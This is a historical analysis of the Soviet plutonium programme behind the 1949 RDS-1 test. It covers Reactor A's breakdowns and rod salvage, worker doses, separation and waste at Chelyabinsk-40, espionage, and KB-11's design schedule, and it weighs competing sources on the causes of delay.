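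By his account, full power lasted less than 17 hours. At 12.50 on 20 June the operators made an emergency stop because of a water leak and high radioactivity. They did not discover until 24 June that the rods in channel 17-20 had overheated and fused. The melted aluminium, the uranium and the surrounding graphite had set into a solid plug. Soviet engineers called this a "goat", a metalworkers' word for metal that has solidified in a furnace.

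Nobody had the tools or instructions to remove a plug of stuck uranium rods. Workers tried to punch the rods out with bars, force them out with jacks and drill through them with hollow cutters, but these attempts failed and exposed the staff to radiation. They then raised the reactor's power, hoping the uranium would melt and run out of the core, but it did not. Finally Kurchatov decided to run the reactor at full power with the plug still in place and no water in that channel, relying on neighbouring channels to carry off the heat. The channel glowed and released radioactive gas. There was a real danger that the graphite would catch fire, but it did not.

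Brokhovich dates this decision to 12 June, before the accident, so the date must be a mistake for one in late June or July. A second plug formed in another channel on 27 July, when the water flow there fell to zero. The staff could not fully clear it either, and the reactor ran with both plugs.

The causes remained unclear for more than a year. On 17 August 1949, twelve days before the bomb test, the staff found two more channels without water and traced the problem to valves that someone had left open. Brokhovich considers this a design defect. The valves were part of the Soviet reactor's own plumbing, so American drawings would not have helped.

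Leaks were a more persistent problem. Damp in the graphite corroded the aluminium tubes from outside, and the tubes leaked more water, which absorbed neutrons. After each leak the operators shut the reactor down for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. Sometimes the stack held so much water that the chain reaction died out by itself, and adding more uranium did not help.

On 5 November 1948 a blizzard caused a separate stoppage by filling the lake intake with slush. The two main pipes, each more than a metre across, floated to the surface. One broke and the other was crushed. Divers from a nearby town took 36 hours to restore the supply, while the reactor stayed shut down and relied on the water left in its tanks.

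By January 1949 the operators could no longer keep the reactor running. Brokhovich says they failed to raise the power after a stop on 12 or 13 January. Medvedev dates the shutdown to 20 January, perhaps the day the managers formally gave up. They decided to replace the lining of every channel with new tubes that had a protective oxide film 5 to 7 thousandths of a millimetre thick, which meant taking out all the fuel.

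### Not enough fuel for a second load

The simplest method would have been to drop all the rods into the pool, send them to Plant B later and fill the new tubes with fresh fuel. Brokhovich, who was there, and Medvedev, who relies on Kruglov and on Slavsky's memoirs, agree that the plant did not have enough fresh rods.

The output of the metalworks supports them. At 8 to 13 tonnes a month, Elektrostal would have made 56 to 91 tonnes in the seven months after the reactor started, or roughly half to three-quarters of a load. Some of that had already gone into the core to replace rods that the operators discharged in the autumn. The reactor was designed to use about 30 tonnes a month, a rate of production that Elektrostal reached only in 1950. By then the project had enough ore but lacked the capacity to turn it into finished rods.

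The staff first tried to slide new tubes over the columns of rods inside the reactor, but this failed. They then pulled rods out through the top with suction cups and grips on cords, because dropping the rods into the pool could damage their thin aluminium jackets and make the rods useless. Workers put the rods in buckets of water, carried them out of the building, measured and inspected them, and later loaded the sound ones back into the reactor. Management paid by the rod, so the men who took the most radiation earned the most. Brokhovich says management halved the rate afterwards.

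Medvedev writes that the staff removed 39,000 rods in 39 days, and that these contained the reactor's whole load of 150 tonnes. But 39,000 rods, at 1.67 kg each, contain only 65 tonnes of uranium, and the total would be only about 82 tonnes even if the aluminium jackets were solid uranium. If the count of rods is right, the workers salvaged about half of a load. Brokhovich gives no number but also describes a partial removal, in which the workers took out only as many rods as they were short of and chose ones that had not been in the reactor for long.

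The plant had no second load of fuel, so it had to reuse irradiated fuel, though probably for only about half of the core. The other half could have been fresh rods from Elektrostal.

### Radiation doses

Even recently loaded rods were dangerously radioactive. Kruglov, whom Medvedev quotes, described the choice as "whether to save the people, or to save the uranium load". Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the uranium. The work continued day and night in six-hour shifts, averaging about 1,000 rods a day.

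Workers at Reactor A received an average of 93.6 rem in 1949, according to Cochran and Norris. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 100 rem received in a short time can cause radiation sickness. The Soviet standard was about 30 rem a year, and the limit for nuclear workers had fallen to 5 rem a year by the time Cochran and Norris wrote. They estimate that people who worked at the reactor during its first decade had a 14% higher risk of cancer than the general population.

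The average covers only staff with recorded doses. Slavsky recalled that all the men at the site, including thousands of prisoners, took part in the salvage, and prisoners had no dosimeters. Medvedev believes the operation claimed more victims than the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He may be right about the scale of the exposure, but he offers no figure, and nobody counted the dead or the sick among the prisoners. The 2,089 cases of radiation sickness he cites from official data come from the entire plant, including the separation works, over several years.

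Kurchatov went into the reactor hall himself and inspected rods one by one. Slavsky wrote that if Kurchatov had stayed to the end, "we would have lost him then". The plant's museum has a film badge of Kurchatov's that recorded 42 roentgens in a single day. For this kind of radiation, a roentgen is about one rem, so he received more than a year's permitted dose that day. Medvedev does not say which day it was, but it was most likely during the salvage. His estimate that Kurchatov worked two or three shifts there is a guess.

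He is also sure that radiation shortened Kurchatov's life. Kurchatov died in 1960, aged 57, after two strokes. Brokhovich attributes the first stroke to years of overwork. The surviving evidence is not enough to separate the effects of radiation from those of overwork.

### What the stoppages cost

By Diakov's figures, Reactor A produced 16.5 kg of plutonium in 1948 and 19 kg in 1949. The 1948 figure must refer to plutonium formed inside the fuel, because Plant B did not open until the end of December. The table compares this output with what the reactor would have made at its design rate of 0.1 kg a day from 22 June 1948. The second row allows for refuelling and maintenance, which in the early 1950s took about 9 days in every 103.

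| Plutonium, kg | 1948 | 1949 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted running | 19.2 | 36.5 | 55.7 |
| Normal refuelling stops only | 17.5 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| Reported output | 16.5 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Output as share of uninterrupted running | 86% | 52% | 64% |

The result for 1948 is surprisingly good, equal to 165 days at full power out of a possible 192. That leaves only 27 days for every blockage, leak and drying-out, as well as the loss of the water intake. On one reading of Brokhovich's date, the first plug alone stopped the reactor until 12 July, which would take up 20 of those days. Either the stoppage was shorter or the reactor sometimes ran above its design power.

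The long shutdown, from 12 January to 26 March 1949, accounts for less than half of that year's shortfall. At the design rate, the reactor would have produced 7.3 kg of plutonium in those 73 days, but its output for the year was 17.5 kg below what uninterrupted running at that rate would have yielded. For the rest of the year it averaged about 65% of design output, despite its new tubes. This is hard to reconcile with Brokhovich's statement that the operators raised the power to 175 megawatts in April. Diakov reports that the reactor produced 130 to 140 grams a day at about that power, and nine months of this would have yielded at least 36 kg, nearly twice the reported total. The increase was probably brief or came later. The reactor had more trouble that summer, including a third plug in June.

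Most of this lost plutonium could not have gone into the first bomb anyway. At the average production rate for 1948, the fuel in the reactor contained 6.4 kg of plutonium, the weight of the RDS-1 charge, by early September. By the end of December it contained more than two and a half times that. Some of the plutonium was in the rods that workers salvaged and put back. But even if those rods held half of it, which is unlikely because they were the newer ones, the other rods would have held about 8 kg. That was enough for one bomb if the later plants lost no more than about a fifth.

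Plutonium made after the restart would have come too late for the test. A hundred days of irradiation from 26 March would have ended on 4 July, and 30 days of cooling on 3 August, leaving less than four weeks for separation and metalworking. Brokhovich also says that the reactor had already irradiated the rods for the first bomb, and that the schedule it could no longer meet was for total plutonium output.

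The shutdown therefore probably did not delay the test, but it left the Soviet Union with roughly one fewer bomb later. The stoppages of June and July 1948, however, came before the reactor had made enough plutonium for a single charge, so each week lost delayed the first fuel. This mattered for the test only if Plant B was ready to receive that fuel.

Kurchatov and his colleagues could not know this in January 1949. According to Medvedev, nobody could calculate precisely whether the fuel already contained enough plutonium for a bomb, and it was not yet clear how much of it Plant B could recover. Waiting for fresh rods to replace the 65 tonnes would have kept the reactor idle for another five to eight months at Elektrostal's earlier rates, or perhaps three if output was already rising towards its 1950 level. At the rate the reactor actually produced plutonium in 1949, the delay would have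 lost 6 to 16 kg, enough for one or two bombs after the first.

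## Plants B and V: separating the plutonium and making the metal

By the end of 1948 Reactor A had made enough plutonium for two and a half bombs, but nearly all of it was still inside the uranium rods. Plant B had to recover about 100 grams of plutonium from each tonne of uranium. Each tonne also contained about the same weight of fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, which gave off nearly all the radiation. *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) quotes Kruglov, the industry's veteran historian, who wrote that the plant had to cut the fission products in the plutonium by a factor of millions. Until it had done so, the operators worked by remote control from behind shielding, and a repair could mean sending somebody into the shielded area. When construction began, nobody in the country had handled more than traces of plutonium.

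### The Radium Institute's process

The Radium Institute in Leningrad, under Vitaly Khlopin, developed the chemistry for separating the plutonium. Khlopin had headed the uranium commission of 1940 and, according to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (Cochran and Norris, 1993), had directed the setting up of the first Soviet radium factory. That experience was useful because radium was much scarcer in its ore than plutonium was in reactor fuel. At Tiuia-Muiun, each gram of radium had required 250 to 300 tonnes of ore, whereas a tonne of irradiated uranium contained 100 grams of plutonium. But the institute's chemists had never worked with anything as radioactive as fuel from a production reactor.

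The Americans had considered four methods of separating plutonium, according to Smyth's published official account. They chose one that had already worked on the first millionths of a gram, developed it on an engineering scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944, and had it running at Hanford by the end of that year. Khlopin's process was of the same general type, in which chemists repeatedly turn one dissolved substance into a solid and filter it off, but it used different compounds. It also recovered the uranium, which mattered because the country was still short of finished fuel. Medvedev notes that irradiation had lowered the uranium-235 content only from 0.71% to 0.69%, so the project could send the recovered uranium to its enrichment plant.

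Stolen information probably helped less here than with the reactor. The Soviet chemists knew from the Smyth Report that this type of separation process worked on an industrial scale, which removed the largest doubt. But because they had chosen different compounds, they could not directly copy American operating experience and had to gain their own.

Khlopin's group reported its results in the top-secret "Blue Book". NII-9, the uranium institute in Moscow, then tested the process in a pilot plant called Installation No. 5. The plant used uranium irradiated in the F-1 reactor, the source of Ershova's 73 micrograms of plutonium in December 1947. The plutonium charge of RDS-1 weighed nearly ninety million times as much as Ershova's sample.

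F-1's fuel was also a poor substitute for fuel from Reactor A. A full year at 24 kilowatts would have produced about 9 grams of plutonium in F-1's 46 tonnes of uranium, or 0.2 grams per tonne. Reactor A's fuel contained some 400 times as much per tonne after its first irradiation, with a matching increase in long-lived fission products. The pilot plant could therefore show that the chemistry worked, but little about how solutions, seals and instruments would behave under intense radiation.

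Construction of Plant B began in December 1946, the month F-1 started and a year before Ershova's sample. The chemists were still learning how the process behaved while the plant was being built. The Americans had also built Hanford before they had much plutonium, but they could test their process at Oak Ridge on fuel from a reactor much more powerful than F-1.

### Was the fuel waiting for the plant?

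Khlopin became the first scientific director of Chelyabinsk-40, and his colleague Boris Nikitin was responsible for the separation technology. Mikhail Gladyshev, later chief engineer of Plant B, joined the plant in mid-October 1948. On 22 December the shift under duty engineer Aleksandra Neretina loaded the first rods for dissolving.

Diakov gives about 100 days for irradiation and 30 to 40 days for cooling. By those figures, the fuel would have been ready six or seven weeks before the plant if the reactor had run without a break, but it had lost about 27 days of full-power running by the end of the year. If the 100 days are days at full power, the irradiation ended around 16 October if the stoppages were spread evenly, or as late as 27 October if they came mostly in the first summer.

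| Step | Date | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor A reaches full power | 22 June 1948 | – |
| First irradiation ends (estimate) | 16–27 October 1948 | 116–127 |
| Fuel ready for separation (estimate) | 15 November–6 December 1948 | 30–40 |
| Plant B loads its first rods | 22 December 1948 | 16–37 |
| Plant B's first product; Plant V opens | February 1949 | 41–68 |
| First plutonium metal | 16 April 1949 | 47–74 |
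| Test of RDS-1 | 29 August 1949 | 135 |

By this estimate, the fuel waited two to five weeks for Plant B, so the plant limited the pace of production in late 1948. If the fuel was irradiated for somewhat longer than the estimate assumes, it did not wait at all. The managers may also have left the fuel in the reactor or the pool for longer because they knew the plant was not ready, in which case the plant caused a longer delay than the table suggests.

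The first batch was probably too small for a bomb. Elektrostal made between 72 and 117 tonnes of fresh fuel between Reactor A's first start and its restart in March 1949. About 65 tonnes would have gone into the half of the core that workers did not refill with salvaged rods. Unless the plant had spare rods, this leaves at most about 50 tonnes to replace the fuel that operators discharged in the autumn. At 0.08 kg of plutonium a tonne, 50 tonnes of discharged fuel would have contained 4 kg, and RDS-1 needed 6.4 kg. The rest must have come from rods removed from the reactor during the repair shutdown, which would have been ready for separation from about the second half of February.

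This second wait for fuel could have delayed Plant B only if the plant had processed the first 50 tonnes by then, at a rate of 0.8 tonnes a day. That is very unlikely, because the plant delivered its first product only that month.

### Losses at Plant B

Nearly two months may have passed between the first rods and the first finished product, partly because the process had many successive stages. In a new separation plant, some of the first plutonium also stays in pipes and filters and on vessel walls until staff rinse it out. Rinsing produces more radioactive liquid, which carries away some of the plutonium.

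A government commission under the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov investigated the plant's waste in the autumn of 1951. According to Kuznetsov (2025), *Засекреченная болезнь и борьба за жизнь* ("The Secret Illness and the Struggle for Life"), the commission attributed most of the excess radioactivity to drained solutions and equipment washings that the design had not provided for. Some plutonium was certainly lost in this waste too, since investigators later found it in the mud of the Techa, the river below the plant. In 1994 the Russian nuclear inspectorate estimated that the open reservoirs at Chelyabinsk-40 and its Siberian counterpart, Tomsk-7, contained more than 10 kg of plutonium, though this had built up over decades.

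The quantities set a lower limit on how much the plants recovered in their first months. Reactor A had formed 16.5 kg of plutonium by the end of 1948, and plutonium formed after the March restart came too late for the test. Plants B and V together must therefore have recovered at least 39% of that 16.5 kg. The true figure was higher because workers put part of the fuel back into the reactor. If the salvaged rods contained as much as half the plutonium, the two plants recovered at least 78% of what was left. Hanford lost about 6% to waste, so a Soviet recovery of between two-thirds and nine-tenths is plausible, but these numbers don't support a firmer estimate.

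Plant B's managers evidently had doubts about its process. They set up an installation in the neighbouring building to test a more advanced process, and a few years later engineers replaced the plant's most complicated department. The stated purpose of the second separation plant, which followed in the 1950s, was a safer and more stable process.

### Plant V

Plutonium from Plant B went to Plant V, where the metallurgist Andrei Bochvar was responsible for purifying it, turning it into metal and making the two halves of the charge. Plant V opened in February 1949, the same month as the first delivery, so neither plant delayed the other for long.

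Radiation from fission products was a much smaller problem at Plant V, but too much plutonium in one vessel could start a chain reaction. The plant therefore used small equipment and processed small amounts at a time, which made the work slow. The safe amount differed from one stage to the next, and until 1951 the staff had only calculated limits. They had to keep track of the plutonium in every vessel and pipe, including any that had settled at the bottom. They often exceeded the limits, and accidental chain reactions were fairly common in the early years.

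Plant V made the first metal on 16 April, seven to ten weeks after the first delivery. It then had to finish the charge in time for KB-11 to assemble the bomb before 29 August. Plant V spent some of that time waiting for Plant B to supply the 6.4 kg of plutonium the charge needed, but the dates alone do not show how long it waited.

### Doses and radiation sickness

Work at Plant B was more dangerous than at the reactor. According to Medvedev, Plant B's staff received an average of 113 rem in 1951, nearly four times the Soviet standard. This was the plant's third year of ordinary operation, yet the average was higher than the reactor staff's in 1949, when the emergency salvage of the rods caused the reactor's highest doses.

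In its first months, the plant had almost no means of measuring doses. Management introduced rules on working conditions only in 1949, after several people had received fatal doses. Respirators that kept radioactive dust out of the lungs followed in 1952, and Cochran and colleagues date the first results of efforts to reduce exposure to the same year. Film badges measured only gamma rays from outside the body, so the recorded averages leave out the dose from any plutonium that workers inhaled.

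As at the reactor, the averages leave out prisoners and soldiers. In 1951 two doctors treated 13 prisoners who had been digging a trench in contaminated soil beside the separation building. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose. Convicts had also built the plant's 151-metre chimney, and the managers chose men with sentences of 10 to 15 years for the job. A former soldier recalled, probably exaggerating, that men fell to their deaths from it every day.

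Nikitin developed radiation sickness and died in 1952, aged 46. Medvedev attributes this to his part in sorting the damaged rods from Reactor A. His ordinary work at Plant B could have contributed as much, given the conditions there.

More time would have prevented some of this. The plant could have trained its staff on weakly irradiated fuel first, and longer cooling would have reduced the radiation from short-lived fission products. But Physics World reports that early plutonium plants, under pressure to produce quickly, often processed fuel before it had cooled long enough. The first fuel Plant B dissolved may have been an exception, since it had probably been cooling until the plant opened.

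### Waste in the Techa

The design called for the most radioactive waste to go into steel tanks for what the planners called "eternal" storage. Treatment works were to clean the rest so that no more than 3 curies a day reached the Techa. The river received 2.75 million curies from the opening of Plant B to 1956. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium, so all the radium from Tiuia-Muiun came to about 20 curies.

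Secrecy helped hide the problem from the plant's own managers. Kuznetsov writes that until July 1951 there were no flow meters or radiation instruments where the waste entered the river. Buildings for concentrating the waste and recovering chemicals from it began operating only in 1952, more than three years after the separation plant they served. According to Physics World, the waste store had already overfilled in 1949.

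Most of the discharge, however, came after the first bomb test, as new reactors sent more fuel to a plant that could not deal with its existing waste. Cochran and Norris date about 95% of it to the period from March 1950 to November 1951, when it averaged 4,300 curies a day, over 1,400 times the design limit. About 1% came later. This leaves roughly 4%, or 110,000 curies, for the fourteen months from the opening of Plant B to February 1950, an average of about 250 curies a day, still some 80 times the limit.

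Kuznetsov misleadingly attributes the irradiation of more than 124,000 people to an emergency release on 3 March 1949. The release may well have happened, but that figure covers everyone exposed along the Techa and the rivers below it, and most of the radioactivity entered the water at least a year later.

Cochran and Norris also inferred from the strontium and caesium in the discharge that practically all the fission products had gone into the river. Their inference relied on an estimate that the plant had separated about 100 kg of plutonium by the end of 1951. Diakov's later figures for the reactors imply that the fuel contained about 400 kg by then, of which the plant had perhaps processed 300 kg. On these figures, the river would have received around a third of the strontium and caesium, and the tanks could have held most of the rest. One of these tanks exploded in September 1957 and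 contaminated a large area.

About 28,000 people lived in 38 villages along the Techa, and many of them drank from it. The 1,200 inhabitants of Metlino, 7 km below the outfall, received an average of 140 rem, more than the average yearly dose inside Plant B. In 1951 the plant's director forbade them to use the water and posted guards on the bank. The staff could not tell the villagers why, so the villagers went on using it. The authorities moved 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1960. A later study of the 28,000 found 37 cases of leukaemia, compared with an expected 14 to 23, but only weak evidence of an increase in other cancers.

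### Eight months from fuel to test

The test came 445 days after Reactor A started and 250 days after Plant B loaded its first rods. Separation, metalworking and the final assembly of the bomb therefore took a little over eight months, longer than irradiation and cooling together.

Most of this time was probably unavoidable. Hanford's separation plant started in late 1944, and the Americans tested their first plutonium bomb about seven months later, in July 1945. This was only about a month faster than the Soviet plants, but by early August the Americans had also made enough plutonium for a second bomb. However, they had three reactors supplying fuel. If seven months is a fair standard for one bomb, the Soviet plants lost about a month in operation, and Plant B had already opened two to five weeks late. Better preparation might have brought the test forward by about two months, to late June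 or early July 1949, provided that KB-11 was ready.

More plutonium from Reactor A would have helped much less. Plant B already had as much fuel as it could process, even though the supply of fresh rods limited the first batch. Only a higher plutonium content in each rod could have saved time. If the fuel had been irradiated to the design figure, the plutonium for one bomb would have come from 64 tonnes of uranium instead of 80. If Plant B needed six months to process 80 tonnes, and the time depended only on the tonnage, the richer fuel would have saved about five weeks. The actual saving would have been smaller, because much of the first two months was spent getting the process to work.

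## The stolen design and the wait for plutonium

Having the plutonium in June or July 1949 would have allowed an earlier test only if KB-11, the design bureau at Sarov, had the rest of the bomb ready by then. KB-11 began work in 1946 with a stolen description of a bomb that had already exploded. Its progress shows how much time such a description can save when the plutonium is not yet available.

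### What the spies delivered

The first important document to reach Moscow, in the autumn of 1941, was the report of MAUD, a committee of British physicists. The committee had concluded in July that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and had recommended a method of enrichment. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with the report at first, because the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trap. By Holloway's account, Kurchatov saw it about a year later and judged that good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

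Information about reactors followed. Chernyshev (2025), a historian of the project from the Sarov weapons laboratory, writes that Kurchatov decided in 1943 to concentrate on plutonium, after learning that Fermi had started a reactor in Chicago. Chernyshev calls the decision extremely risky because the Americans were also still pursuing several enrichment methods.

The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and theoretical physicist who had settled in Britain. He approached the Soviet embassy in London in 1941 and refused payment. Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion before he moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944, so he could report first on enrichment and then on the bomb. From Los Alamos he reported that plutonium made in a reactor spontaneously emits so many neutrons that a bomb goes off too early if it brings the pieces together slowly. The Americans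 had therefore turned to implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium quickly from all sides. Soviet physicists could not have measured the neutron emission themselves because they had no plutonium samples.

Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, according to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In September he reported how much uranium-235 and plutonium the Americans were producing and described ideas for better bombs. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing on information about implosion independently of Fuchs since late 1944, and David Greenglass, an army machinist there, added rough sketches.

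The intelligence covered the bomb's design much more fully than the industry needed to produce it. For reactors and plutonium separation, it showed mainly which methods had worked, not how to purify the graphite or protect the reactor's tubes. According to Shamberg, however, the bomb's designers had data on the nuclear charge but not on how to detonate it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, instead credits Fuchs with key information on implosion. Both accounts can be right if Fuchs explained the principle and Soviet engineers had to develop the firing equipment themselves.

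### Why Kurchatov's team checked everything

In a 1992 interview, Khariton called RDS-1 a replica of the American bomb and said that any other course would have been "inadmissible" at the time. He and Kurchatov were under pressure to finish quickly, and Stalin and his aides doubted that Soviet designers could produce an original bomb. Project veterans told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, with execution for the leading scientists. The review in The New York Review of Books treats such a list as real. Holloway thinks it probably never existed, because nobody has found it, but takes the story as a sign of what the scientists feared.

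Copying the American design was safe only if the intelligence about it was genuine. Khariton and Smirnov quote Kurchatov's worry that the reports might be a "fabrication, directed at disorientation of our science". Some of the intelligence was misleading. Shortly before the first American test, Beria received a report that it would take place on 10 July 1945 with a yield of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. The test took place on 16 July with about four times that yield. The agents had probably reported the American plans and forecasts accurately, but a designer in Moscow could not tell which other numbers had changed.

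Secrecy required still more checking. Only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew they were following an American design. Kurchatov could not give the other designers the American answers, so they received general instructions and had to work out and justify each choice on their own. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov acquired a reputation for remarkable intuition.

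This work used up part of the time that the stolen design had saved. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, conclude that intelligence made the short schedule of 1946 possible but could not replace independent experiments, theory and design. Goncharov, who later wrote the history of RDS-1 with Ryabev, belonged to the Sarov laboratory and had a reason to emphasise its contribution. Former intelligence officers such as Pavel Sudoplatov, who claimed in the 1990s that spies were the bomb's true creators, had a reason to emphasise espionage. The amount of work at Sarov supports Goncharov. KB-11 detonated more than 100 tonnes of explosives while developing RDS-1, in experiments that included hundreds at small scale and dozens that used a tonne each.

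### KB-11 at Sarov

The government founded KB-11 on 9 April 1946 as a branch of Laboratory No. 2. Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister of transport engineering, became its director and Khariton its chief designer. The bureau took over a munitions plant at Sarov, a small settlement beside a former monastery about 400 km from Moscow, and the place disappeared from Soviet maps.

In June the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) set out the bureau's tasks and supplies. The builders could start without approved plans or cost estimates. Zernov received three aircraft, up to 5,000 technical books and 1,200 metres of carpet. For secrecy, the resolution called the bomb a "jet engine", plutonium "heavy fuel" and the detonators "spark plugs".

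The American description showed what to build, but Soviet factories had never made most of the parts. The resolution divided the preparatory work among design bureaus that had served the munitions, armaments and tank industries during the war. The Institute of Chemical Physics in Moscow took on much of the theory. KB-11 had to combine the results, test the explosive charge on models and then at full size, work out how much plutonium the bomb needed, and develop the neutron source that would start the chain reaction at the right moment.

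In 1947 the design bureau KB-11 had 1,285 employees, but only 36 were researchers and another 86 were engineers or technicians. Its first four laboratories were due to start work between September and December 1946. According to Shamberg, they started only in the spring of 1947, so KB-11 was several months behind schedule before it had done any experiments.

### The official deadlines

Kurchatov at first expected a bomb in 1947, and the original 1945 plan adopted that date. The June 1946 resolution gave Khariton ten days to write the technical specification, and on 1 July he signed one in very general terms. The resolution also required KB-11 to design the main components by 1 July 1947 and build five complete bombs without plutonium by 1 September. The table shows how the test date moved.

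| Deadline set | Date for testing RDS-1 | Why the project missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1947 | Beria told Stalin that the project could not keep to the dates |
| June 1946 | 1 January 1948 on the ground, 1 March 1948 from an aircraft | Main components unfinished; Reactor A not yet running |
| February 1948 | 1 March 1949 | No plutonium metal until 16 April |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 | – |

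The February 1948 decree acknowledged that the main components were late and attributed the delay to the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. It did not give the reactor as a cause, but it was a plan for KB-11 and would naturally deal with KB-11's own problems. The reason given for the last delay in the table is inferred from the production dates.

None of these deadlines left enough time to make plutonium. Stalin's starting date for Reactor A, 7 November 1947, was 55 days before the ground test was due, less than the 64 days of full power that one bomb required. If the reactor had started then and everything afterwards had taken as long as it actually did, the test would have taken place around 25 January 1949.

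The later deadline, 1 March 1949, was more realistic but still tight. Irradiation and cooling took at least 130 days, and the Americans had needed about seven months from opening their separation plant to their first test. To meet the deadline at that pace, Reactor A would have had to reach full power in the second half of March 1948, but it did so three months later.

Stalin received the project's leaders in the Kremlin on 9 January 1947 to hear a report on their progress, and according to Chernyshev, no one was harshly punished for the missed deadlines. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the 1949 test was "well behind schedule" from the Soviet point of view and that he thinks Kurchatov had been too optimistic.

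### Which was ready first?

The following table lists the work on the bomb alongside the work on its plutonium. Most of the dates for the non-nuclear parts come from Shamberg.

| Date | Non-nuclear parts | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| April 1946 | Government founds KB-11 | Government orders construction of Reactor A |
| Spring 1947 | KB-11's laboratories start work | Reactor A under construction |
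| July 1947 | Design of main components due, not finished | Slavsky takes over the delayed plant |
| February 1948 | Government admits delay and resets the deadline | Reactor A still unfinished |
| June 1948 | Government adds further tasks | Reactor A starts and reaches full power |
| July 1948 | Experiments settle the mass of the plutonium charge | Rods fuse in two reactor channels |
| December 1948 | Last design problems under study | Plant B opens |
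| January 1949 | All design problems solved | Reactor A shuts down for repairs |
| February–April 1949 | Extensive tests | First product from Plant B, then first metal |
| August 1949 | Tests end | Plant V makes the metal parts of the charge |
| 29 August 1949 | Test of RDS-1 | Test of RDS-1 |

KB-11 was late too. It solved the last design problems about 18 months after the date set for the main components, while Reactor A started only seven months late. But the bureau could fall further behind without delaying the bomb, because its original schedule allowed no time for most of the work between starting a reactor and finishing a bomb.

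Plutonium arrived last. According to Chernyshev, Plant V made the two plutonium hemispheres for RDS-1 in August 1949. The bomb exploded on the 29th of that month, so staff had at most four weeks to move the finished hemispheres from the Urals, check them and assemble the device in Kazakhstan. If KB-11 had been holding up the test, the hemispheres would probably have been ready earlier and stored for some time. A year earlier, the designers had also settled how much plutonium the charge needed, so Plant V did not have to wait for that decision.

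It is harder to say how long the lack of plutonium delayed the bomb. KB-11 ran its test programme from January to August. The engineers may have needed all that time, in which case they and Plant V finished at almost the same time. Or they may have kept testing because there was no plutonium yet and they had every reason to be careful. The second explanation is more likely, at least for the last few months. On 3 March 1949 the government ordered the assembly plant at Sarov to produce 20 RDS-1 bombs a year, which suggests that it considered the design essentially settled. Filling that order would have required 128 kg of plutonium a year, three and a half times the design output of Reactor A.

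KB-11 also had people to spare for other weapons. It began experiments on a better bomb of its own in the spring of 1948, and in June 1949 Kurchatov and Vannikov visited Sarov to discuss the hydrogen bomb. The Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* reports that the bomb's mechanisms had passed drop tests before the nuclear test. The engineers needed the drop tests to prepare a weapon that an aircraft could carry, not to explode a device on a tower.

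KB-11 would therefore probably have been ready for plutonium in late June or early July, when smoother work at Plants B and V might have delivered it, but probably not much earlier. If Reactor A had started on time and the plutonium had been ready in January 1949, the designers would only just have solved their last problems, and the design bureau would have limited the schedule. The test site could also have caused a delay. Construction began in 1947 and took two years, so the site may not have been ready much before the summer.

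### Three explanations for 1949

Most accounts attribute the date of the first Soviet bomb to the difficulty of producing fissile material. A history by the Nuclear Museum mentions trouble with both plutonium and isotope separation, and states that the production reactor worked satisfactorily only in the autumn of 1948, when the bomb was only months away. Holloway gives the same two causes and adds that if enriched uranium had been available earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium bomb, which has a simpler design. He says from memory that the reactor closed for a year, but the long shutdown lasted 73 days. His main point still agrees with the table above.

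Another explanation is that Stalin decided too late. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created the Special Committee only on 20 August 1945, almost four years after the MAUD report reached Moscow. Before then the project was small, and even its leaders had modest ambitions. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Carnegie Quarterly asks what would have happened if Stalin and Beria had listened to their spies instead of waiting for Hiroshima.

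Chernyshev answers that an earlier decision would hardly have helped, because the country lacked uranium. By his figures, Soviet mines delivered 2 tonnes of uranium in concentrate in 1944 and 7 tonnes in 1945. His 1945 figure is only half the one usually given, but either amount was far too little for Reactor A. The large stocks in Germany were out of reach until the spring of 1945.

This argument is strong for ore but weaker for the rest of the project, because engineers still had to make the metal and build the plant after they had the captured uranium. With a few tonnes of uranium, they could have developed the metal process, the graphite and a reactor design during the war, then started construction as soon as the German oxide arrived. That might have saved a year or more, though it would have taken scarce specialists away from the war effort while the war's outcome was uncertain. A decision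 in May 1945, when Kurchatov asked for more staff, would have saved three months at most.

The political decision therefore explains why the industrial work started in 1945, and production explains why it took four years. Lack of design knowledge cannot explain the date of the first bomb, since KB-11 had a description of the American design before it had a building. The review in The New York Review of Books notes that the Soviet crash programme took about as long as the American one, although the Americans had to discover that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union already knew this, but its industry was smaller and the country was in ruins.

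### How much time did espionage save?

Estimates of the total time saved mostly fall between one and two years, though some are higher. Shamberg reports that several Russian publications put the value of the American design at a year of work. Carnegie Quarterly's article gives 1951 or 1952, 16 to 40 months after the actual test, as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have had a bomb without any intelligence. Holloway himself said only, in 2018, that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without intelligence, but more slowly.

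A year saved in design is not necessarily a year saved on the test. Suppose that KB-11 had solved its last design problems in January 1950 instead of January 1949. If it really needed seven months of tests after that, the explosion would have slipped by a full year, to August 1950. If it needed hardly any, the test could have taken place in January, a delay of five months:

delay to the test = delay to the design − time the bomb spent waiting for plutonium.

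On these assumptions, the American design therefore saved five to twelve months. It did not speed up plutonium production, but without it the design bureau would have finished after the plutonium plants.

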